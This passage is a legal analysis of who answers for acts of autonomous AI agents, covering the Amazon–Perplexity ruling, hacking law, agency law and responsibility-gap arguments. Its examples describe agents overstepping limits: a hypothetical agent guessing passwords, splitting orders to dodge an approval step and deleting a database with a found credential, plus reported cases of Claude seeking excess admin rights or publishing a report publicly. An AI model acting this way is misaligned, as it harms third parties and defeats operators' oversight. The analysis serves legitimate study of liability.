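On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona, in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*. The Software & Information Industry Association, an industry group, supported the request. In its brief, summarised in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the association complained of "profound uncertainty about when the operator of an agentic AI tool answers" for it. The association meant Perplexity by "operator", and thought the panel had ignored Perplexity's control over the Assistant. The court refused the request on 10 September and left the panel's ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court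 Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the trial court.

### What the ruling leaves open for more independent agents

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Its holding covers only access under the anti-hacking statutes, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon.com on the evidence before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims such as negligence. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and the trial court may still hear better evidence.

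The court also remarked that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for liability where an agent has greater autonomy or communicates more directly with a website. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) emphasizes control, and notes that the court declined to decide whether a developer with a different degree of control over its agent might itself be accessing the site.

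On either reading, the alternative to the user is the company that provides the agent. An agent could become far more capable without becoming an individual, a company or an association, so the definition of "whoever" would still exclude it. Under this statute, more independence from the user might make an act count as the provider's instead of the operator's, but it would not make the act the agent's own.

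The path of the messages, which the court relied on, is harder to defend as a general test. Two versions of the purchasing agent could both guess the wholesaler's password, one running in the office manager's browser and the other connecting to the wholesaler from the provider's servers. On the panel's reasoning, the break-in could be the office's in the first case and the provider's in the second, although the agent behaved identically and the same people made the same choices. Network records make the path easy to prove, but the path reveals little about who chose the act. Companies can also design around the test, and Wilson Sonsini already advises them to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit.

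The decision is also a limited guide to unrequested acts, because Amazon's complaint was about shopping that its customers had asked for. The court did not have to consider an agent that entered a computer its user had never mentioned, as the purchasing agent did.

### Crimes that nobody intended

A court can attribute an act to someone without finding that the person had any particular intention. If a court extended the Ninth Circuit's reasoning and held that the office manager had accessed the wholesaler's computers, the manager would still not necessarily have committed a crime. The CFAA punishes intentional access without authorisation, and the manager intended to buy toner.

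Nobody else had the intention either. The provider and the developer did not know that the wholesaler existed. The agent's log may contain a plan to guess the password, which would be good evidence of intent if a clerk had written it, but a court cannot convict the agent. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it (Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators at a hearing on 30 September 2026 that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

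Some offences require less than intent to cause harm, but they can still require an intentional act. The CFAA, for example, makes it a crime to damage a computer recklessly, but only for someone who intentionally accessed it without authorisation. Civil claims can raise the same difficulty. The Assembly committee asked how claims that require intent, such as fraud or defamation, would work when an AI system is the source of the harm.

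Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through someone blameless. If a poisoner has an unsuspecting nurse give the fatal dose, the nurse is an "innocent agent" and the law treats the poisoner as the killer. Federal law has a similar rule, which punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if they did it themselves. The prosecutor does not have to show that the go-between intended anything, so an AI agent's lack of a legally recognised mind does not prevent a conviction. The innocent-agent doctrine strictly concerns people, but a court that regards the AI agent as a tool can reach the same result more directly, as it would for someone who kills with a trap.

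This answers Weil only in part, because the person behind the act must still have the guilty mind. If the manager had told the agent to get into the wholesaler's system, the agent's freedom to choose the method would be no defence. A manager who read in the log that the agent was guessing passwords, and left it running for the savings, would also be at serious risk of conviction, at least for any break-in after that day. But a manager who knew nothing has not committed this crime, because the doctrine cannot supply the guilty mind.

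One defence of this outcome is that no one goes to prison when a lorry's brakes fail through nobody's fault, and the injured may still receive compensation. The comparison is weaker for agents because an operator can benefit from not knowing what its agent does. A company that never reads its agent's logs keeps the cheap toner and stays innocent of hacking, while a more careful competitor that reads them gains knowledge that could be used to convict it. Some criminal courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it, but a prosecutor must then prove that the operator suspected something, and many operators will never have looked at the logs.

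### The proposals in Washington

The Trump administration holds that existing liability law works better than new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for their AI would do the most to keep it safe. At the end of that month, AI executives at the White House signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm.

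This approach depends on existing law making somebody liable. Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt it does, because of the intent problem and because it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it is to blame. Ohm is more hopeful about civil claims, and told the senators that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could hold AI companies to account. But he also asked Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which suggests he does not think existing law is enough.

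Several members of Congress want to change the law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would amend the CFAA. That month, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summarises a further bill, which would apply product liability law to AI systems. The table's details of the Hawley-Murphy bill come from a Taiwanese press summary by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

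| Proposal | Who would answer | What would make them liable |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Murphy bill | The operator | Knowing that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | The developer | Lacking reasonable safeguards against hacking, when it knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
| Trahan's draft CLAIM Act | The developer | Harm by its agent, even if the developer took reasonable care |
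| AI LEAD Act | The developer | A product fault, such as defective design or failure to warn |

The office company would probably avoid liability under all of these, because it did not know what the agent would do. The exact wording of the Hawley-Murphy bill matters. Before its introduction, Roll Call described Hawley's plan as making users liable for "reckless deployment", which could cover a manager who noticed a serious risk and ignored it. A requirement that the operator knew what the agent would do is harder to meet, and operators would keep much of the advantage of never reading the logs.

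The bill is stricter with developers. Its "should have known" wording sets a negligence standard, so a developer could face criminal penalties for a break-in that it neither wanted nor noticed. That would fill part of the gap that Weil describes. AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their own models had hacked government websites and outside companies, so the developer of a leading model could hardly claim not to know that models can hack, and would have to defend its safeguards instead.

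Trahan's draft would help the wholesaler most, because the wholesaler would not have to prove carelessness. The objection is that the developer may have had little say in what happened, since it did not write the manager's instruction and may not have built the harness that let the agent log in to new sites without approval. If only the developer had to pay, the office company would have less reason to impose limits such as an approval step, unless the developer could recover part of the cost from an operator that had left them out.

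## Testing for instruction: what the operator asked for and allowed

In the disputes over the toner contract and the wholesaler's damaged database, the office company would first argue that nobody told the agent to do it. That could mean that no command covered the particular act, that no person was there when the agent acted, or that the operator had not permitted the act.

Any one of these can be true without the others. If the agent orders paper at 3 a.m. under its standing instruction, nobody is present, but the manager has asked for the order and allowed it. If the manager watches the agent sign a five-year contract and says nothing, the manager is present but gave no command about the contract. If the manager has told the agent never to log in to other companies' systems, the agent lacks permission to guess the wholesaler's password, no matter who is watching.

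An operator has little basis for disowning an agent's action unless the agent lacked permission for it. People use agents so that they don't have to command or supervise each step, so a test that counted only actions someone was instructing at the time as the operator's would exclude most of what agents do. The law has long dealt with the same ambiguity between uninstructed and unauthorized acts by clerks, brokers and other human agents.

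### Authority at the moment of acting

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules, drawn from court decisions. An agent has actual authority if, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the act. An instruction given two months earlier can still support that belief, so the agent does not always need a new one.

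Authority also extends to unmentioned acts that are necessary or incidental to what the principal wants. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* gives the example of someone asked to repair brakes. That person needs no separate permission to turn a half-inch socket anticlockwise, but the request would not cover opening a research laboratory to develop new braking technology.

Most disputes fall in between. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. that must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything, and the assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. They conclude that the assistant probably had authority, because the task was urgent, the boss gave no direction, and people commonly use FedEx.

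Instructions to AI agents can leave much more open. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) discusses an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction does not specify the platform, the customers or the kinds of transaction. Under agency law, a human agent should interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes ask the principal for clarification.

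A clerk told to keep the office supplied with toner and keep costs down could reasonably choose the brand and the supplier, but most clerks would ask before committing the company for five years. The assistant with the urgent document had no chance to ask. The purchasing agent could have waited until morning, unless the discount was about to expire, so its actual authority to sign is doubtful.

The supplier has a second argument, apparent authority, which protects outsiders who could not know what the principal told the agent. It exists if something the principal did led the outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. An agent cannot create it just by claiming to have authority. Here the supplier would point to the signature service, which the company had set up in its own name. A private instruction to the agent never to sign for more than a year would not defeat this argument.

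Permission can even come after the act. In *Ratification*, Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, describes how a principal can accept an unauthorised act and be in the same position as if the agent had had authority when acting. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, also titled *Ratification*, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant facts. If the office manager reads the five-year contract and decides to keep the discount, the company has ratified it, but paying the first invoice without noticing the term would not be enough.

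A principal who ignores warning signs is more likely to be held liable. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) summarises a case about an unlawful advertising text message, sent by a firm that found customers for other businesses. The recipient sued five companies, claiming they had ratified the message. Four escaped liability because the firm was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The fifth did have an agency relationship with the firm, but it escaped liability because it did not know of the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. An operator who had left many alerts unread could not easily claim to have had no such information.

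### Detours and frolics

Claims for harm follow a different rule, because an injured stranger never relied on anyone's authority. An employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of employment, which Section 7.07 of the Restatement defines as assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. An act falls outside that scope if it is part of "an independent course of conduct" that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

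Lawyers call a small departure from an assigned job a detour and a larger one a frolic. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the lawyer Zefang Wu traces the idea to *Joel v. Morison*, an English case from 1834. A driver who takes a roundabout road to a customer is on a detour, and the employer is still liable for an accident. If the driver borrows the van to visit a friend in another town, that is a frolic, and the employer is not liable.

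In *Vargas v. Riverbend Management LLC* (2024), a McDonald's worker shouted a racial slur at two customers after a quarrel over a cup of ice. He was on shift, walking back through the restaurant's car park after delivering another order. The trial court found that the insult was not meant to serve the employer, and the Maine Supreme Judicial Court upheld its judgment for the restaurant. But the higher court also quoted a comment to section 7.07 under which careless work, mistakes and even disregard of the employer's instructions do not by themselves take an employee outside the scope of the job.

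If the purchasing agent were an employee, this rule would probably make the company answer for the break-in. The agent guessed the password while doing its job of finding cheaper toner, and an express ban on logging in elsewhere would not change that. An agent that used the company's server to mine cryptocurrency for no business reason would be much closer to a frolic. The previous edition of the Restatement adds factors that make the break-in a less clear case, including whether the employer supplied the means of doing harm, how far the act departed from the normal method, and whether it was seriously criminal. The company supplied the browser, but the other two factors favour the company.

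So a lack of permission can free a principal from a contract but still leave an employer liable for harm. English law does not extend vicarious liability to AI systems, so the employer's liability is only an analogy for the break-in. It is still a reason not to treat disobedience as enough to make an act someone else's.

### Rules written for agents with interests of their own

The obvious objection to borrowing these rules is that they exist to control people who might cheat. Kolt describes self-interest as the primary cause of agency problems among humans, which the law addresses with a duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl add that an agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and software cannot. They also say the rules discipline human agents through fear of damages, lost pay or prosecution, which software does not feel. Under the Restatement, as Dalton Powell noted in 2020, programs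 are mere instruments of the people using them, not agents.

Some of the rules are harder than others to apply to an AI agent. An investigator can ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the manager's instruction without assuming that the AI agent believed anything. Apparent authority and ratification depend on what people believed and chose, so they apply almost unchanged. Scope of employment is harder to transfer because the exception for frolics depends on what the employee intended. Applying it to software requires other evidence of the purpose the act served.

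In 2000 the legal scholar Margaret Radin wrote that a computer "will not embark on a frolic of its own". Kolt, who quotes her, points out that such remarks predate current agents by decades, and finds limited but growing evidence of AI agents pursuing interests of their own. Even an agent with no such interests might serve the company that built it rather than its user, for example by using a customer's confidential information to train new models.

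Wu proposes a test for computer access. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task shares the user's right to enter a website, unless the provider used the visit for its own projects. This test gives the same result wherever the agent runs, unlike one based on the path of the messages, which the Ninth Circuit relied on in Amazon's case. But Wu assumes that the agent was carrying out a task for the user. If a user asks for cheap toner and the agent breaks into a computer system to get it, the user chose the task but not the method, and the provider may have gained nothing from the break-in.

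Desai and Riedl would rely less on legal duties and more on application programming interfaces, or APIs, the fixed channels one program uses to make requests of another. An agent cannot buy anything unless the seller's software accepts the order, so the seller can refuse orders it does not want. This works well for orders through an API but less well for an agent with a browser, which can use any page built for people, including a login page.

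### An agent with no mandate

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from September, Ferreira (2026) defines autonomy by whether anyone holds a mandate over the agent. A mandate is an authorisation that sets out what an agent may do on someone's behalf, and that person can revoke it. An agent under a mandate is a delegated agent, and the person who holds the mandate answers for its behaviour. An agent without one is autonomous, even if a person originally gave it its goals, and responsibility rests with the owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. An agent that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous in this sense, but a coding agent completing a developer's task is not.

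Under this definition, an agent could work unsupervised for a month and devise every step itself without becoming autonomous, as long as its mandate remained in force. If the agent did become autonomous, its owner would be responsible instead of the principal.

The definition is most useful when one party runs the agent and another gives it its mandate. Suppose a software firm runs a purchasing agent for an office company. The company cancels the service in June, but the firm forgets to switch the agent off, and in July the agent orders forty chairs. The company revoked the mandate when it cancelled, so the firm is responsible for the order.

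The test is harder to apply if nobody cancels the agent's authorisation. Suppose an agent still orders toner for a printer that the office has thrown away. The manager who set it up left two years ago, and the successor has never heard of it. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who compares agents like this to space junk, "satellites lobbed into orbit and then forgotten". Nobody has revoked the authorisation, and the company could revoke it tomorrow if it knew about the agent. Yet it is strange to say that the company still authorises the orders when nobody there remembers doing so.

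If the company runs the agent itself, it is responsible either way, because it is both principal and owner. The classification matters only if the software firm runs the agent. In that case, the software firm pays for the toner if forgetting a mandate ends it, and otherwise the company pays.

The rules for human agents favour making the company pay. Under the American Law Institute's text, actual authority can end through death, agreement or revocation, or when circumstances should reasonably lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. The list does not include forgetting, though removing the printer from the inventory might be such a circumstance. Even then, a seller who had filled the company's orders for years could keep relying on apparent authority for as long as that was reasonable. This seems right, because if forgetting ended an agent's authority, the operators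 who kept the worst records would find it easiest to deny responsibility for their agents.

### Scales of autonomy

None of these rules requires a measurement of autonomy, but an investigator will often come across one. Feng and colleagues rank agents' autonomy by the role left to the user, which can be operator (here, a user who directs the work step by step), collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The office manager had no approval step before the signature, so for that act the manager was an observer. The scale describes how much user involvement the design requires, not what the manager allowed.

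Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed in 2025 to score autonomy by inspecting the code that runs an agent, without running it. They look at the impact the agent can have and the oversight built into the code. The approach suits an investigator with incomplete logs, who could check the code to see whether the harness could ever have stopped to ask before a signature. The investigator would also need the settings from the day of the signature, because a user might have switched that step off.

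In a February 2026 study, Anthropic had its model Claude score 998,481 tool calls from its customers' systems for autonomy, from 1 to 10. Low scores meant following explicit human instructions, and high scores meant operating independently. Groups of calls that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6, and groups that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2. Yet the reminders were clearly the acts of whoever set them up. A high score can result from a standing instruction that works well, so it is poor evidence that an act was not the operator's.

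Four narrower quantities are more useful, provided that the investigator applies them to the disputed act and not just to the agent in general.

### How long since a person last did something

The investigator subtracts the time of the last human input from the logged time of the disputed tool call. Deciding what counts as input is harder. A typed message clearly counts, a click on an approval button probably does, and a schedule that someone saved a month ago might.

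Published figures depend on similar choices. Anthropic timed Claude Code from when it started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The growth to over 45 minutes was in the longest 0.1% of these turns, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by a software vendor, instead defines a turn as activity between one human input and the next. If an agent finishes a job and a timer restarts it an hour later, Anthropic's method gives two turns and Jellyfish's gives one.

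Time is also a rough guide to how much an agent did alone, since a faster model does the same work in fewer minutes. A long gap shows that nobody was there, which matters if the operator had promised a customer or regulator that somebody would be. But the operator may still have asked for what the agent did.

### How much of the work a person approved

The investigator counts the tool calls and sorts them by how each was approved: by a person's click, by a rule a person had written earlier, by an automated check, or not at all.

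Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. It infers that these users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Among its business customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The 87% and 67% figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

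Newer figures suggest that a user's click to approve an action may be weak evidence of what the user meant to allow. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

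Anthropic published these results to justify replacing approval clicks with its own product, and testers in an artificial project had less to lose than people working on their own code. But the gap between single actions and plans was observed in real use, so an approved plan is better evidence of what an operator wanted than an approved command. A record of 200 clicks in one afternoon mainly shows that the operator had the chance to refuse.

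Under Claude Code's old default, if an action had no approval click, the user had chosen to let the agent act without one. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A user who never touched the settings has now left the approvals to the provider, so it is harder to argue that this user deliberately gave up control.

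### How specific the instruction was

To measure how specific an instruction was, the investigator lists every decision made between the instruction and the disputed act, then marks who made each one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to do this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and separated planning, such as what to build, from execution, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

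For the toner contract, the manager decided to buy toner and to favour low prices. The agent chose the supplier, decided to sign without asking, and set the length of the term, which is the decision in dispute. The term would still be the agent's decision even if the manager had made nine out of ten decisions, so an average across all the decisions is less useful than knowing who made the disputed one.

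The number of actions that follow an instruction is a poor substitute for this list. In Anthropic's data, each prompt led to about ten actions on average. Prompts from users whom the classifier rated as experts led to about twelve, and those from novices led to about five, even though precise directions were one of the signs of expertise. A very exact request can therefore lead to a long chain of unsupervised actions.

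Vague instructions can be a deliberate grant of discretion, as Kolt notes of human agents, so they do not prove that an operator wanted less done in its name. An operator might also keep them vague so that it can later deny having authorized an action. It helps to check whether the agent asked for clarification. In the February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If the log shows that the agent asked about the five-year term and the manager replied "whatever is cheapest", the instruction was more specific than it first looked.

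### Actions outside the permissions

The investigator first reconstructs the permissions as they stood at the time, from the settings, the written instructions and any company policy that the agent had received. Each tool call then belongs to one of four groups:

- the operator had expressly allowed it;
- the settings allowed it and no instruction mentioned it;
- the settings allowed it but an instruction forbade it;
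- the settings blocked it and the agent found a way round.

Settings often allow far more than anyone wants, so counting only the calls they should have blocked would miss many unwanted ones. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. For 5%, the rule covered any command, and another 43% had allowed whole programming languages, which is nearly as broad.

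Instructions can also set limits that don't appear in any system setting. In one incident inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check stopped both attempts. An investigator who looked only at what the employee's account could do might not have counted either attempt as unauthorised.

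Anthropic examined agent sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade each for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that was not explicitly requested and was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live company database appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the rates across all use could be far lower.

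They also measure whether the user requested an action, not whether the user permitted it. In the sessions with manual approval, the user may have approved the action that did the damage. That action would be unrequested but permitted, so an insurer who read 6.3% as the rate of unauthorised acts would be confusing the lack of a request with the lack of permission.

### One log, two sets of counts

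Suppose the office company has tightened its settings since the toner contract. Someone must now click to approve an order above $200 or the opening of an account with a new supplier, unless a standing rule allows it. The agent's instructions name three "usual suppliers". One morning's log reads as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The manager types: restock coffee and toner, keep costs down |
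| 09:01 | The agent checks the inventory |
| 09:03 | The agent compares prices |
| 09:05 | The agent asks for approval of a $240 coffee order and waits |
| 11:40 | The manager clicks "approve" and the agent places the order |
| 11:52 | The agent opens the website of a supplier that is not on the list |
| 11:55 | The agent opens an account there under a standing rule |
| 12:09 | The agent orders toner for $190 |
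| 12:10 | The agent orders the same toner again for $190 |

The company refuses to pay for the toner. Its investigator and the supplier's investigator both study this log of seven tool calls, and both read it correctly.

| Quantity | Company's investigator | Supplier's investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time from last human input to the second toner order | 190 minutes, counting only typed messages | 30 minutes, counting the click |
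| Share of actions approved | 1 of 7, counting clicks among all calls | 2 of 2, counting only calls that needed approval and accepting the standing rule |
| Decisions made by the manager | 2 of 6: to buy toner and to keep costs down, but not the supplier, the account, the quantity or the second order | 2 of 3, treating everything after the choice of supplier as routine |
| Actions outside the permissions | 3, treating the list of suppliers as a limit | 0, treating the list as a suggestion |

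Each choice of definition is defensible, but each investigator has made all four in the client's favour. A judge can reduce the problem by setting the definitions before either side counts and by asking for the log as well as the totals.

The totals also don't show why the agent ordered the toner twice. If its notes just before 12:09 contain a plan to split a $380 purchase so that neither half needs a click, it got round a limit the manager had set. If they show that the first order returned an error and the agent tried again, the second order was an ordinary mistake in the job it had been given.

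## Testing for foreseeability: whether the operator could have expected the act

The foreseeability test is whether the operator should have expected the act, regardless of whether the operator permitted it. Human buyers sometimes split orders to get under spending limits, so a careful manager might have watched for an agent doing the same with its toner orders.

Autonomy seems to matter most here, and philosophers have argued for more than twenty years over whether a machine's unpredictability excuses its operator.

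### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines leave nobody who can fairly answer for what they do. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. Matthias calls this having control.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the operator, by listing what the machine will do. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is.
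3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict it. Because it learns by trial and error, its mistakes are part of how it works and not a defect.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it is faster or better informed than they are.
5. Society will not give these machines up, since simpler programs cannot do the same jobs.
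6. Society must therefore either blame people for things they could not control, which is unjust, or accept that nobody is responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The maker might be able to prove that the lift's average waiting time will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted what it would do that day.

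The argument fits the office agent only in part. Its model normally stops changing once training ends, so the agent does not learn as the lift does. But its behaviour still depends on what it reads, such as a supplier's web page, and Matthias expected the influence of a machine's surroundings to grow as its maker's influence shrank. The fourth and fifth steps are weaker, because the manager could have checked a five-year contract in a minute and the company could go back to buying toner by hand.

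Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, poses a harder case for the argument. An autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, not through a targeting error but for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow compares its programmers to the parents of grown children, because they could not control what it learned after it left them. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer, so the remaining candidate for responsibility is the officer who sent it.

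### Answering for the decision to deploy

The officer is arguably responsible, having known the aircraft was unpredictable and sent it anyway. Similarly, an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will miss and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that existing autonomous weapons should be treated this way.

Sparrow denies that it works for much more autonomous ones, because he thinks autonomy is more than unpredictability. A child sent by a commander to kill someone may be more reliable than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child decides whether to do it, and the commander does not control that decision. Sparrow argues that if a machine really chooses its own targets, punishing the officer for its choice is unfair even if the officer could have predicted it.

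In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) says that a person controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen when they gave an order and would not happen when they did not. An officer who orders an aircraft to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs one particular column, since in similar situations it might have picked another target or none. But the officer does control whether there is any risk of a bombing.

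To show that this is enough for responsibility, Himmelreich describes a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer does not control which of them dies, but is plainly responsible. Since the killer also has bad intentions, Himmelreich adds a case without them, in which a mountain rescue commander orders a risky rescue and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander wanted both to survive and may deserve no blame, but still has to answer for taking the risk.

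The office manager is in a similar position. The manager controlled whether an agent with an unrestricted browser went looking for cheap toner, but not whether it guessed this wholesaler's password. The manager could also have chosen not to deploy the agent, as Himmelreich's claim requires. But Himmelreich treats knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility, so his argument does not show that the manager knew enough about the risk.

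The harder problem is how much the operator needed to know. If knowing that an agent is unpredictable counted as foreseeing whatever it does, every act of an agent would be foreseeable and the test would never excuse anyone. To know what to guard against, an operator needs a more specific warning than "anything might happen", such as a warning that agents with browsers sometimes guess passwords.

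In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens would avoid the problem by replacing foresight with consent. They propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. A company can do much the same by promising its customers to pay for any harm its agent causes. Holding someone responsible is less unfair if they consented, but an injured stranger benefits only if somebody has volunteered to take responsibility.

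Even if somebody pays, people may still want to punish a wrongdoer but find nobody who is guilty. Himmelreich cites John Danaher's term for this, a "retribution gap". IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* also separates two excuses the officer might offer: that the robot's act was unforeseeable, and that it went beyond the officer's control or authorisation. The second excuse can be true when the first is false, as may be the case with the split toner order.

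If a company set up an agent and can switch it off, the case for a responsibility gap is therefore weak when someone seeks compensation and stronger when someone seeks punishment. The reply about deployment fails altogether if nobody is left to make the decision. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies.

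### What has to be foreseeable

The law requires less foresight than Matthias does. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that responsibility for a human agent's acts or a machine's failure depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took against them. A negligence claim generally requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, but not the exact way it came about.

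Two cases show the difference between an unforeseeable kind of harm and a foreseeable kind that happens in an unforeseeable way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned an eight-year-old boy. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held the defendant liable because anyone could have expected a lamp to burn a child. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire. The oil was likely to foul the wharf, but the court accepted that nobody could have expected it to burn on water. The defendant did not have to pay for the fire damage, because it was a different kind of harm from fouling.

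The result therefore depends on how one describes the act. Suppose the office company shares a stockroom database with the firm upstairs, and the manager asks the agent to remove duplicate entries. The agent's own login does not let it delete anything, but the agent finds an administrator's password in an old file, logs in with it and deletes everything.

Any event can be foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how much detail the description includes. Suppose a manager asks an agent to delete some entries, and "the agent deleted the database" and "the agent used a credential it was not given" are both true descriptions of what it did. The manager should expect the first when asking software to delete entries, but the second would surprise more people.

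The firm upstairs is claiming for lost data, so a court would probably treat the deletion as the kind of harm and the use of the password as the way it happened, which favours the firm. If the agent had used the same password to open staff medical records and email them to a supplier, the harm would have been a loss of privacy, which a manager would not necessarily be expected to foresee even if they should have foreseen deleted records.

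When it is less clear which description to use, it helps to ask which precaution the claimant says was missing. Many American courts require that the harm result from the same risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. If the claimant says the company should have kept a backup, it only matters whether someone should have expected data loss from any cause. A claimant who complains that someone left a password in a file has to show that a reasonable person would have expected an agent, or an intruder, to find and use it.

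This rule also weakens an argument that Reed and colleagues take from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. Explanations help predict which error will come next, but a manager can foresee that an agent might delete too much, and keep a backup, without knowing why it would happen.

### When something comes between the operator and the harm

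A defendant can also point to an intervening cause, which is an event that happens after the defendant's careless act and helps to produce the harm. If the event is so unexpected that the defendant should no longer have to pay, American lawyers call it a superseding cause.

The law on human choices suggests that an agent's own choice is not a superseding cause, however autonomous the agent is. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers were supervising seven young offenders on an island. While the officers were in bed, the young men took a boat and damaged a yacht. The government argued that it could not be liable for what other people freely chose to do. The House of Lords held that the government could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care, because an escape by boat was just what the officers should have been guarding against.

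Those young men had far more autonomy than any office software, and they could be punished for what they did. If their choices did not automatically relieve the people who should have supervised them of liability, an agent's choices should not automatically relieve its operator. California's AB 316 also rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

A prompt injection is more likely to relieve the operator of responsibility, because whoever hid the text did so to cause harm, and another person's deliberate wrong often frees someone who was only careless. But as such attacks become more common, courts will increasingly expect operators to guard against them. An operator would have a stronger argument if the provider had removed a safeguard overnight without telling anyone, since the agent that did the damage was no longer the one the operator had chosen.

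### What a clean test record proves

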